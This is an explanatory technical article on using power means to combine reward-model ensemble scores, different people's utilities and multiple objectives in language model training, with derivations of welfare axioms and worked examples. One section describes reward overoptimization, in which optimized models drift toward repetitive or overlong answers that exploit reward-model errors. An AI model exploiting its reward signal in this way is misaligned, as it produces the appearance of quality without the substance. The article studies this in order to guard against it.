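# Power means for combining reward models and people's preferences

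## Two reasons to combine scores

A power mean is a formula that combines several positive scores into one number. Its one adjustable setting, the exponent p, controls how much the low scores count. When p = 1, the result is the ordinary average, and as p falls, it moves toward the lowest score. Economists use power means to compare outcomes that are good for some people and bad for others. AI researchers use them, and closely related formulas, to combine the scores used to train language models.

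Suppose two answers to the same question each get three scores out of 10. Answer A gets 9, 8 and 1, and answer B gets 6, 5 and 4. A has the higher average (6 against 5), but B has the higher minimum (4 against 1). Picking one of them requires a rule for combining the scores, and choosing a sensible rule requires knowing what the scores measure. They may be three attempts to measure one thing, the value of the answer to three different people, or one user's marks for accuracy, clarity and format.

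### Reward models and their use in training

In language model training, the scores usually come from reward models, which learn from human or AI judgments to give an answer a numerical score. Developers often build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The training data are mostly comparisons. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

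To get from these choices to numbers, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model gives the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. The scores therefore have no natural zero, which is awkward for power means because they need positive numbers.

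Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a reward model to train a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they apply reinforcement learning, which has the language model produce answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. It is now one part of a longer training process that also uses rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

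Because reward models make mistakes, developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the language model's output distribution away from that of the starting model. The name refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. In the version that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used, the reward for an answer becomes

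score − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely as it was at the start loses about 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the trained model's answers is the KL divergence itself.

Best-of-n reaches higher scores without further training. The language model produces n answers to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Researchers put this method on the same KL scale with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. Each further unit of KL takes nearly three times as many samples, so the compute required grows quickly.

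Both methods look for answers with high scores, but a bad answer can also score high. Overoptimization occurs when optimization keeps raising the score while true quality stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connected it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The problem persists in newer models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes performance that can level off or decline once the KL divergence exceeds a certain budget.

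Part of the cause is selection. If the score equals true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then by a formula that Gao and colleagues derive, only half of an answer's lead over the average score is real and the rest is error. This explains why high-scoring answers are worse than their scores suggest, but not why quality would fall, since true quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. Quality falls only if the errors are worse than this. Optimization can lead to such errors, as Liu and colleagues discuss, because it moves the language model toward answers that were rare or absent in the comparison data. A reward model can be accurate on the answers that annotators saw and badly wrong about the repetitive or overlong ones that the optimized model starts to produce.

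### Several estimates of one quantity

A single reward model may be wrong, so one remedy is to train several and combine their scores. An ensemble is a set of reward models that all estimate the same thing. Coste and colleagues usually trained five, on identical data and with identical settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which ten reward models with the same training still disagreed about the same prompts and answers.

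When two estimates of the same quantity differ, at least one is wrong, so disagreement within an ensemble is a sign of error that a developer can see without knowing the true value. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes using the average of the members' scores as the estimate and their standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty. But reward scores have no fixed zero point, so two members can agree on every comparison while their scores differ by a constant. The standard deviation then signals uncertainty that does not exist.

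On this reading, the scores 9, 8 and 1 for answer A mean that either the low score is a serious underestimate or the other two are serious overestimates. We can't tell which from the numbers alone. But if A won a search through a thousand answers, there is some reason to suspect the high scores, because such a search tends to select overestimated answers. Coste and colleagues' argument for the minimum applies here, since the lowest score doesn't overestimate an answer as long as at least one member doesn't. The average can still be too high, because a large enough mistake by one member can pull it up. The minimum is a cautious way to protect an ensemble against mistaken scores, but one member can cause a good answer to be rejected by scoring it too low.

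How much caution is reasonable here is a statistical question. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) applies the same idea to elections. On one view of voting, there is a correct outcome and each vote is a noisy perception of it. Condorcet used such a model in the 18th century, in which every voter ranks two candidates correctly with some probability above one half. Given a model of the noise, the voting rule is to choose the outcome that makes the observed votes most probable. For numerical scores with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance, the same reasoning leads to the ordinary average. Someone who prefers the minimum for an ensemble must then think either that the errors behave differently, as they may well do under heavy optimization, or that overestimates do more harm than underestimates.

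### Several people with different interests

Conitzer and Sandholm contrast this with another view of voting, in which voters simply have different preferences and the vote is meant to find a compromise. On this view, there is no correct answer for the voters to get wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of one user who prefers a detailed answer and another who finds the same answer too verbose. Neither is mistaken, and both could know every fact about the answer and still disagree.

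A stakeholder is a person or group whose preferences count in a decision. Economists describe those preferences with a utility, a number for how good an outcome is for one person. A welfare function combines everyone's utilities into a single number for ranking outcomes. The average and the minimum are both welfare functions. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) treats the power means as a natural family of such functions.

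If the scores in the opening case are utilities, answer A gives two people three points more than B does and gives the third person three points less. Whether the two people's gains justify the third person's loss, which would leave them with 1 out of 10, is a moral or political question, not a matter of correcting faulty measurements. The comparison also assumes that a point means the same for each person, which is far from obvious. When the scores represent stakeholders' utilities, the purpose of combining them cautiously is to avoid neglecting any one person.

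Treating a conflict of interest as error can destroy the information that a compromise requires. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example with two equally large groups and three options:

| Option | Utility for group 1 | Utility for group 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

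Suppose a developer pools the comparisons from both groups and discards the record of who made which. Every option then beats every other exactly half the time, so a single reward model has no basis for scoring them differently. It may favor A or C by chance in the sampling, which leaves one group with nothing. If each group has its own reward model, choosing the option with the highest minimum score selects B. A person who cares only about the average loses nothing in this example, because all three options have the same average. Anyone with a more cautious welfare function needs separate scores for the two groups.

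Standard RLHF pools different people's preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the usual approach treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting preferences as noise around a common truth. This assumption is easy to make. Coste and colleagues, for example, noted that human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75% of the time, and imitated this in their experiments by flipping a quarter of their training labels at random. Random flips are a fair model of carelessness but a poor model of two groups that consistently want different things.

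Real annotations contain both mistakes and differences of interest. *NUTMEG* (2025) criticizes models of annotator skill that treat consensus as correct and disagreement as error, because they risk discarding valid labels from minority groups. Its own model allows different groups to have different true labels while still discounting noise. A systematic pattern of disagreement suggests a difference of interest, since mistakes tend to scatter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that annotators sometimes answer when they have no underlying preference at all, in which case there is neither a truth to estimate nor an interest to protect.

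A developer may also face estimation error and conflict between groups in the same decision, since each group's utilities are estimated from limited data. Zhong and colleagues handle the two separately. For each candidate policy, meaning a way for the language model to respond, their method takes the least favorable utilities still plausible given the comparisons and combines them across groups with an explicitly chosen welfare function. More comparisons narrow the range of plausible utilities and so reduce the allowance for error, but they don't determine which welfare function is right.

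### Several objectives for one user

The same formulas are also used to combine scores for different objectives, which neither estimate one quantity nor belong to different people. A single user may want an answer to be accurate and also to follow a required format. *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies the welfare function from economics to such objectives. The mathematics is the same, but a low score here means that the answer fails at one of the objectives, and the score can be a correct measurement.

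In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use two rewards of this sort to train language models to call external tools. A correctness reward runs from −3 to 3 and compares the tool calls with the right ones. A format reward is 1 if the output has the required structure and 0 if it does not. They report that such rewards are commonly added together. In a plain sum, an output with correctness 3 and a broken format scores 3, the same as an output with correctness 2 and the right format. But the broken output may be useless to a program that can read only the required format.

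Under an average, strong performance on one objective can hide a critical failure on another, a weakness that Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call constraint neglect in *RVPO*. Giving more weight to low scores protects against such a failure, but how much more depends on the task. A missing safety warning may spoil an answer completely, whereas a slightly clumsy style rarely does, and a rule that always follows the lowest score would treat them alike. The user can help set the balance between objectives, because the same person gains from better accuracy and suffers from a broken format, and can say how much of one is worth giving up for the other, whereas two stakeholders with opposed interests have no one who experiences both sides of the trade-off.

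## What the exponent does

For n positive scores x_1, ..., x_n, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p(x) = ((x_1^p + ... + x_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

A power mean raises every score to the power p, averages the results, and then takes the power 1/p to return to the original scale. Suppose answer A scores 9, 9 and 1, and answer B scores 5, 5 and 5. With p = 0.5, the square roots of A's scores are 3, 3 and 1. They average 7/3, and squaring that gives 5.44. B's power mean is 5 for every exponent, because its scores are all equal. The power mean is thus a single score that could replace each of an answer's scores and leave the answer equally good. With p = 0.5, A is exactly as good as an answer that scores 5.44 three times, so it is better than B.

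Some scores may need to count more than others from the start. The weighted power mean replaces the plain average with positive weights that add up to 1:

M_p(x; w) = (w_1 x_1^p + ... + w_n x_n^p)^(1/p)

*An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2021) gives a reason to allow this. Weights can represent group sizes, in which case splitting a group into smaller groups with the same score doesn't change the result. For example, a score of 9 with weight 2/3 and a score of 1 with weight 1/3 give the same results as A.

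### From the maximum to the minimum

With p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, which is 6.33 for A. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. A's reciprocals are 1/9, 1/9 and 1, so its harmonic mean is 27/11, or 2.45.

The exponent 1/p is undefined at p = 0, so the power mean is defined there as a limit. When p is close to 0, x^p is close to 1 + p log x. If L is the average of the logarithms of the scores, the average of the x^p is then close to 1 + pL, and (1 + pL)^(1/p) approaches e^L as p goes to 0. e^L is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. For A it is the cube root of 81, or about 4.33.

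For the upper extreme, factor out the highest score m:

M_p(x) = m × (average of (x_i/m)^p)^(1/p)

When p is positive, the average in the brackets lies between 1/n and 1. As p grows, raising any number in that range to the power 1/p brings it closer to 1, so the power mean approaches m, the maximum. The same argument with the lowest score gives the minimum as p goes to −∞.

| Exponent p | Name | A = (9, 9, 1) | B = (5, 5, 5) | Small gain at 1, valued in units at 9 |
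|---|---|---|---|---|
| +∞ | Maximum | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 7.37 | 5 | 1/9 |
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 6.33 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | | 5.44 | 5 | 3 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 4.33 | 5 | 9 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 2.45 | 5 | 81 |
| −5 | | 1.25 | 5 | 531,441 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 1 | 5 | Unlimited |

The power mean rises with p unless all the scores are equal. A's value therefore rises from 1 to 9 while B's stays at 5, and the two cross once, near p = 0.29. A wins above that exponent and B wins below it.

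When the scores within each answer are unequal, the ranking of two answers can reverse more than once as p varies. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* shows that with n equally weighted scores, it can reverse up to n − 1 times. Suppose answer C has scores 1, 125 and 216, and answer D has scores 8, 27 and 343. D has the higher average (p = 1), 126 to 114. At p = 0.5, C leads by 80.3 to 78.3. On the geometric mean (p = 0), D leads again, by 42 to 30. The ranking reverses at p = 2/3 and p = 1/3, so lowering the exponent doesn't always shift a decision in the same direction.

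*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes in p can also lead to very different decisions. When two options are nearly tied, though, choosing the wrong one loses little value as measured by the power mean. Someone who should use p = 0.35 but uses p = 0.25 picks B over A, even though at p = 0.35 B is worth 5 and A is worth 5.13. The same mistake matters much more to the third person, who gets 5 under B and 1 under A.

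Kim and colleagues respond by computing a small set of policies that includes a good one for every exponent up to 1. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighborhoods, a single policy from their main algorithm achieved at least 71% of the best available value at every exponent they checked. With four policies, the best of the four at each exponent achieved at least 99.8%. In that setting, a decision-maker could compare four concrete plans instead of choosing an exponent in the abstract.

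### What a gain for one person is worth

The table's last column comes from the derivative of the power mean. Raise both sides of the definition to the power p, so that M_p^p equals the average of the x_j^p, and differentiate with respect to one score x_i:

p × M_p^(p−1) × ∂M_p/∂x_i = (1/n) × p × x_i^(p−1)

Dividing through gives the weight on that score:

∂M_p/∂x_i = (1/n)(x_i/M_p)^(p−1)

Differentiating the average logarithm gives the same formula at p = 0. The ordinary average gives every score a weight of 1/n. For A, the geometric mean gives the score of 1 a weight of 1.44 and each 9 a weight of 0.16. Raising the 1 to 2 lifts the geometric mean from 4.33 to 5.45, while raising a 9 to 10 lifts it only to 4.48.

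The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between two people. Both n and M_p cancel, and a small gain for person i is worth

(x_j/x_i)^(1−p)

times the same gain for person j. For people at 1 and 9 this is 9^(1−p). Under the geometric mean, one unit at the bottom is worth nine at the top, and under the harmonic mean it is worth 81. Only the ratio of the two scores matters, so the rate between 10 and 90 is the same, and so is the rate if a third person's score changes.

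These rates hold only for small changes, because they depend on the scores, which every transfer changes. Under the geometric mean, a rise in one score from 1 to 1.01 offsets a fall in another from 9 to about 8.91, close to the rate of nine. But a rise from 1 to 2 doubles the product, so it offsets a fall from 9 to 4.5, a rate of only 4.5.

If one score x_i rises by 1% and the others stay fixed, the power mean rises by about x_i^p/(x_1^p + ... + x_n^p) percent. For A's low score, this share is 5% with the average, 33% with the geometric mean and 82% with the harmonic mean. With the geometric mean, a given percentage gain therefore counts equally no matter whose score rises.

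Economists measure the cost of inequality in a closely related way. The Atkinson index, which Anthony Atkinson introduced in 1970, is the fraction by which a power mean falls short of the average, so that

M_p = average × (1 − Atkinson index)

with the index's inequality-aversion setting equal to 1 − p. For A at p = 0, the index is 0.32. Someone who accepts that exponent would give up 32% of the total score to have the rest divided equally.

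### Averaging before or after the power mean

When p is at most 1, the power mean is a concave function of the scores, so the average of two outcomes' score vectors has a power mean at least as large as the average of their power means. When p is at least 1, the power mean is convex and the inequality reverses.

When the outcome is uncertain, the order of averaging matters. Suppose a policy picks one of three people at random to get a score of 1 and gives the other two 9. Each possible outcome has a geometric mean of 4.33, which is worse than B. But each person's expected score is 6.33, so the geometric mean of the expected scores is also 6.33, which is better than B. Kim and colleagues treat both calculations as legitimate. They recommend combining the scores within each outcome first when the result of a single run matters most, and averaging each person's scores first when the policy runs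 many times and rewards accumulate. A single draw that decides who gets a scarce treatment fits the first case, and a daily lottery for a minor inconvenience fits the second.

### A variance penalty as an approximation

When the scores are close together, a power mean is nearly the average minus a penalty for their spread. Write each score as the average m plus a deviation d_i. For small deviations,

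x_i^p ≈ m^p × (1 + p d_i/m + p(p − 1) d_i²/(2m²))

Averaging removes the middle term, because the deviations add up to zero, and turns d_i² into the variance. Taking the power 1/p then gives

M_p ≈ mean − (1 − p) × variance/(2 × mean)

For the scores 6, 5 and 4, the mean is 5 and the variance is 0.67. The approximation gives 4.933 for the geometric mean, and the exact value is 4.932.

The approximation works badly for A, whose scores lie far apart. A's variance is 14.2, so the approximate geometric mean is 5.21, well above the true value of 4.33 and also above B's 5. Anyone relying on the approximation would choose A, although the true geometric mean favors B. Below about p = −3.75, the approximate value is less than A's lowest score of 1, which is impossible for a true power mean. The error comes from a large spread relative to the mean, and strongly negative exponents make it worse.

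The variance penalty is also the same whether the outlier is low or high. The scores 3.67, 3.67 and 11.67 have the same mean and variance as A, but their geometric mean is 5.39, more than a point higher. A variance penalty lowers both answers' scores equally, while a power mean with p below 1 is more sensitive to the low outlier.

Because the penalty is divided by the mean, it shrinks when a constant is added to every score, which raises the mean but leaves the variance unchanged. With 2 points added to every score, A becomes (11, 11, 3) and B becomes (7, 7, 7), and A now wins on the geometric mean, by 7.13 to 7. Cousins shows that as the constant grows without limit, the power mean with any finite exponent ends up agreeing with the ordinary average. The location of zero therefore matters as much as the exponent, and reward models don't define a zero point.

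### How close a finite exponent comes to the minimum

For any negative p, the power mean satisfies

minimum ≤ M_p ≤ n^(1/|p|) × minimum

The upper bound holds because every x_i^p is positive, so their sum is at least minimum^p and their average is at least minimum^p/n. Raising both sides to the power 1/p, which is negative, reverses the inequality and gives the bound. With three scores, the bound is 3 times the minimum at p = −1, 1.25 times at p = −5 and 1.12 times at p = −10. A comes very close to the bounds at p = −5 and p = −10 because its other scores are so much higher than its lowest.

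*Tight Approximation Algorithms for p-Mean Welfare Under Subadditive Valuations* (2020) uses this bound to replace the power mean with the minimum when p is very negative. Once p is at or below −n log₂ n, the power mean is at most 2^(1/n) times the minimum. Kim and colleagues start from how close the two must be and solve for p. If the minimum must be at least a fraction α of the power mean, then p = −log n/log(1/α) is low enough. For α = 0.9, this is about −10 with three scores, −24 with 12 and −66 with 1,000.

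Larger groups need more extreme exponents because the formula averages over everyone. With one person at 1 and 999 at 9, the power mean at p = −5 is 3.97, compared with 1.25 with one person at 1 and two at 9. The exchange rate between 1 and 9 is the same in both cases, but the larger group has many more people at 9, each contributing a little.

A power mean very close to the minimum can still rank two answers differently than the minimum does. At p = −5, A has a value of 1.246 and ranks above an answer with scores (1.2, 1.2, 1.2), although that answer has the higher minimum. The minimum also gives (9, 9, 1) and (1, 1, 1) the same value, whereas a power mean with any finite exponent ranks the first higher.

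### Scores at or near zero

If any score is 0 and p is 0 or less, the power mean is 0. The formula is undefined in this case because it would require dividing by zero or taking the logarithm of zero, so Cousins adds a small positive amount to every score and takes the limit as that amount goes to zero. An answer with scores 9, 9 and 0 then ranks below one with scores 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Exponents between 0 and 1 penalize a zero less. The mean of 9, 9 and 0 is 4 at p = 0.5, but only 0.16 at p = 0.1.

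Some designers want this effect. *GTAlign* (2025) combines welfare scores for the user (U) and the language model (L) as √(UL), partly so that the total stays at zero if either score is zero. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gives to the tokens, or pieces of words, in an answer. One token with a probability near zero collapses the whole reward, so the model has to do well on every token.

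The geometric mean has a drawback in training because it gives every outcome with a zero score the same value. When two of three scores are 0, raising one of them to 5 leaves the geometric mean at 0, so the optimizer gets no signal for the improvement.

Zeros can also come from how developers scale scores. Min–max scaling gives the worst candidate 0 and the best candidate 1 on each measure, even if they barely differ. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that recommends lists of items to shoppers, uses this scaling and then combines predicted clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases with a weighted geometric mean. To keep a single zero from making the whole reward zero, it raises every scaled score below 0.0001 to 0.0001. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI, applies a floor of 10^−9 to its three measures and notes that this barely affects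 the other scores.

The geometric mean depends heavily on the floor used to replace a zero score. Suppose a candidate scores 1 on two of three equally weighted measures and 0 on the third. Its geometric mean is 0.001 with a floor of 10^−9 and 0.046 with a floor of 0.0001, while its plain average is 0.67. The smaller floor makes the calculation possible, but a zero still lowers the geometric mean almost as much as it would without a floor.

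Scores just above zero cause problems when they have to be estimated from data. In an example from Cousins, one group always receives a utility of 1, and a second receives 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. The geometric mean of their average utilities is √q. If q is 0.01, the true value is 0.1, but a sample of 100 people from the second group has a 37% chance of containing no successes, which would give an estimate of 0. Lowering that chance below 5% takes about 300 people. The ordinary average changes by only 0.005 between q = 0 and q = 0.01. The steep slope at zero occurs for exponents from 0 up to but not including 1. For negative exponents, the weight on a score never exceeds n^(1/|p|).

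### Exponents above 1

When p is greater than 1, the exchange rate favors people who already have high scores. Moving one point in A from a person at 9 to the person at 1 gives (8, 9, 2). The average stays at 6.33 and the geometric mean rises from 4.33 to 5.24, but the quadratic mean (p = 2) falls from 7.37 to 7.05. In economics, the Pigou–Dalton principle requires that such a transfer not make things worse. Power means of utilities satisfy it only when p is at most 1, and they increase after the transfer only when p is below 1. *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026) applies the principle to the successive rounds of a learning problem instead of to different people, so an exponent below 1 favors moving reward from good rounds to bad ones.

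For losses, where lower numbers are better, the direction reverses, and exponents above 1 make the choice more cautious. Suppose one option causes losses of 1, 1 and 9 and another causes losses of 5, 5 and 5. The first has the smaller average, 3.67 against 5. But its quadratic mean is 5.26, while the second's is still 5, so someone minimizing that mean would choose the equal losses. In the limit as p goes to +∞, the choice depends only on each option's largest loss.

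Subtracting these losses from 10 gives the scores of A and B, but the resulting rule isn't equivalent. The ranking of the losses flips near p = 1.81, while the ranking of the scores flips near p = 0.29. Subtracting from a number other than 10 would change the second value. Cousins concludes that in general no such conversion preserves the trade-offs, except for the average and the worst case.

In an experiment in the same work, Cousins trained a linear classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, minimizing power means of the losses of five racial groups, weighted by population, with p from 1 to 32. As p rose, losses on the training data generally increased for the white and Asian groups and decreased for the others. At first most of the improvement went to the Black group, which made up 9.64% of the population. At higher exponents the Native American group, with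 0.96% of the population and an even higher loss, improved sharply. But overfitting also grew with p, because the result came to depend on groups with only a few hundred people, which magnified the errors in those groups' data.

### Similar formulas

A p-norm omits the division by n. For a fixed number of scores and a positive p, it ranks answers exactly as the power mean does, but the two values can move in opposite directions as p increases. A's norm falls from 19 at p = 1 to 12.8 at p = 2, while its power mean rises from 6.33 to 7.37. Duplicating every person changes the norm but not the power mean.

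An ordinary weighted sum gives each person a fixed weight, regardless of how well off they are. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, A gets 4.2 and loses to B. If the first person scored 1 instead of the third, A would get 7.4 and beat B. A power mean with equal weights gives both versions of A the same value, because the extra weight goes to whoever has the low score.

The median doesn't depend on how low the lowest score is. A's median is 9, and it would still be 9 if the third score were 0.01. This makes the median useful for discarding one faulty measurement, but it doesn't protect one person in three from being treated badly.

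Averages of the lowest few scores do respond to that person. A's two lowest scores average 5, which ties with B. These averages are generalized Gini functions, a larger class that sorts the scores and gives each rank a fixed weight, with the largest weight on the lowest score. Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, discusses this class alongside the power means and proposes a broader family that contains both. Under a Gini function, the exchange rate between the lowest and highest scores is the same whether the highest is 9 or 2, as long as the order stays the same. Under a power mean, the rate changes with the ratio of the two scores. At p = 0, it is 9 in the first case and 2 in the second. Gini functions also accept negative scores, and adding a constant to every score never changes their rankings.

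## Axioms that lead to the power mean

Medians, fixed weighted sums and Gini functions also combine several utilities into one number, so we need a reason to prefer the power mean. Economists have looked for such a reason by listing axioms, conditions a reasonable welfare function should meet, and proving which formulas meet them all. Anyone who rejects these formulas must reject at least one axiom, which makes it easier to see what the disagreement is about.

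In this approach, u = (u_1, ..., u_n) is a list of positive utilities, one for each person, and W(u) is the welfare they produce. W depends only on the utilities, an assumption economists call welfarism. Freedom or a fair procedure therefore counts only to the extent that it makes someone's life go better.

### Five axioms

Monotonicity requires welfare to rise whenever one person gains and nobody loses:

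W(u_1, ..., u_i + ε, ..., u_n) > W(u) for every ε > 0

A variance penalty can violate monotonicity. If the rule is the average minus the variance, utilities of 4 and 6 give 5 − 1 = 4, but utilities of 4 and 9 give 6.5 − 6.25 = 0.25. In an ensemble of reward models, a developer may want this drop because the models disagree more about the answer. When the numbers are two people's utilities, the rule scores the outcome as worse even though one person has gained and nobody has lost.

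Symmetry requires that it make no difference who has which utility:

W(u_1, u_2, u_3) = W(u_2, u_1, u_3), and likewise for every other reordering

A rule that counts only person 1's utility violates symmetry, since it ranks (9, 1, 1) above (1, 9, 1).

Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking. If every outcome in a sequence is at least as good as u, and the sequence approaches v, then v must also be at least as good as u. The same must hold for "at most as good". In symbols, with ≽ for "at least as good as", the sets {v : v ≽ u} and {v : u ≽ v} are closed for every u. A rule that counts how many people have a utility of at least 5, and uses the average only to break ties, violates continuity. It ranks (5, 5) above (4.9, 100), (4.99, 100), (4.999, 100) and so on, but below (5, 100), the outcome this sequence approaches.

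Separability requires that people unaffected by a choice not influence how it is ranked. If the choice affects only persons 1 and 2, then for any utilities c and d of person 3,

W(a, b, c) ≥ W(a′, b′, c) implies W(a, b, d) ≥ W(a′, b′, d)

and the same holds for every other way of dividing people into affected and unaffected. Generally, a Gini function violates this. Take one that gives the lowest utility a weight of 3, the middle one 2 and the highest 1, and suppose persons 1 and 2 can have either 2 and 10 or 5 and 5. If person 3 has 1, the equal option wins by 18 to 17. If person 3 has 10, the unequal option wins by 36 to 35.

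Independence of common scale requires that multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leave the ranking unchanged:

W(u) ≥ W(v) implies W(cu) ≥ W(cv) for every c > 0

The product of the values 1 + u_i meets the other four axioms but violates this one. It ranks (1, 9) above (2, 5), by 20 to 18. Multiplying every utility by ten reverses the order, with (20, 50) scoring 1,071 and (10, 90) scoring 1,001.

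### From the axioms to a formula

With at least three people, any rule that satisfies monotonicity, continuity and separability must rank outcomes by a sum, f_1(u_1) + ... + f_n(u_n), where each f_i is an increasing function. Symmetry makes the function the same for everyone. The economists Gérard Debreu and W. M. Gorman established this result and the next step, which uses the scale axiom.

Separability leads to a sum because it lets us measure one person's gains against another person's losses. Suppose a fall in person 3's utility from 4 to 2 cancels a rise in person 1's from 1 to 2, and would also cancel a rise from 2 to 4 or from 4 to 8. Those three rises are equal steps in welfare, so f(1), f(2), f(4) and f(8) must be evenly spaced, as they are when f is the logarithm. Separability ensures that the steps stay equal whatever utility person 2 has. Repeating this with smaller steps determines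 the rest of f.

With only two people, separability adds nothing. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) points out that monotonicity already settles the ranking if one of them is unaffected. Other rules can then meet all five axioms, such as twice the lower utility plus the higher utility. This rule always gives twice as much weight to a small gain for the worse-off person as to the same gain for the better-off person, while the relative weight under a power mean depends on the ratio of their utilities.

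The scale axiom determines the shape of f. Under a sum of transformed utilities, a small gain for someone at a is worth f′(a)/f′(b) times the same gain for someone at b. This rate must stay the same when both utilities become c times as large:

f′(ca)/f′(cb) = f′(a)/f′(b)

Setting b = 1 and writing g(a) for f′(a)/f′(1) gives

g(ca) = g(c) × g(a)

The only continuous positive functions with this property are powers, so f′(a) is proportional to a^(p−1) for some number p. Integration gives three cases, apart from constants that don't affect the ranking:

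- f(u) = u^p if p > 0
- f(u) = log u if p = 0
- f(u) = −u^p if p < 0

The minus sign keeps f increasing. This short derivation assumes that f has a continuous derivative, but the theorem itself doesn't need that assumption.

The five axioms determine only how outcomes rank. For utilities of 9, 9 and 1, the sum of logarithms is 4.39, the product is 81 and the geometric mean is 4.33, but all three formulas rank every pair of outcomes the same way. Cousins adds two axioms to choose among such formulas. The first requires that multiplying every utility by c multiply welfare by c. Doubling 9, 9 and 1 raises the geometric mean to 8.65, which satisfies this axiom, but it raises the sum of logarithms to 6.47 and the product to 648, which violate it. The second axiom requires that welfare be 1 when everyone's utility is 1.

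Together the two additions imply that if everyone has the same utility e, welfare is also e. The welfare of any unequal outcome is therefore the equal utility level that would be just as good:

n × f(e) = f(u_1) + ... + f(u_n)

Solving for e gives the power mean. Welfare then has the same units as utility, so we can say whether a group is above or below the welfare of the whole population.

The extra axioms don't affect choices between certain outcomes, but they can affect choices when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a coin flip gives everyone either 1 or 9, and the alternative gives everyone 4 for certain. The expected power mean of the coin flip is 5 for every exponent, so the coin flip is better by this measure. The expected average logarithm is 1.10 for the coin flip and 1.39 for the certain outcome, so the certain outcome is better by that measure. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*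 (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) defines an aligned agent as one that maximizes the expected sum of future power means, with later ones discounted. Under this definition, even a very negative exponent doesn't make the agent averse to a risk that everyone shares equally.

The axioms so far allow the exponent to depend on the number of people, so it could be 1 for three people and 0 for four. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) rules this out with a weighted version of the axioms. It requires welfare to stay the same when a group is split into two parts that each have the group's utility and whose weights add up to the group's weight. This requirement links populations of different sizes. It also covers the case of two groups, because either one can be split to make a third.

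### How the transfer principle limits the exponent

The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle, under which moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one must not reduce welfare, dates from work by the economists Arthur Pigou in 1912 and Hugh Dalton in 1920. In symbols, for utilities a < b and any transfer δ up to half the gap,

f(a + δ) + f(b − δ) ≥ f(a) + f(b)

This holds for every such transfer only if f′ never increases. Since f′(u) is proportional to u^(p−1), p can be at most 1.

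Given the other axioms, a weaker principle has exactly the same effect. Cousins's 2023 paper considers requiring only that at least some transfer from the person with the highest utility to the person with the lowest do no harm. This rules out p above 1, because f′ then increases everywhere and even the smallest equalizing transfer reduces welfare. The result therefore holds even for someone who thinks the original principle demands too much equality by covering every transfer between any two people.

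The principle concerns transfers of utility, not money. Someone who uses the ordinary average can still favor moving money from rich to poor, because a dollar may add more to a poor person's utility. The principle also leaves many choices open. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) compares computer models that assign benefits to five people. One gives everyone 0.8, and another gives 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The unequal benefits have a higher total, so no series of transfers can turn one outcome into the other, and the principle doesn't rank them. Heidari and colleagues judge the unequal outcome better, because four people gain substantially and one loses less than 3%. Every power mean with an exponent above about −64 also ranks it higher.

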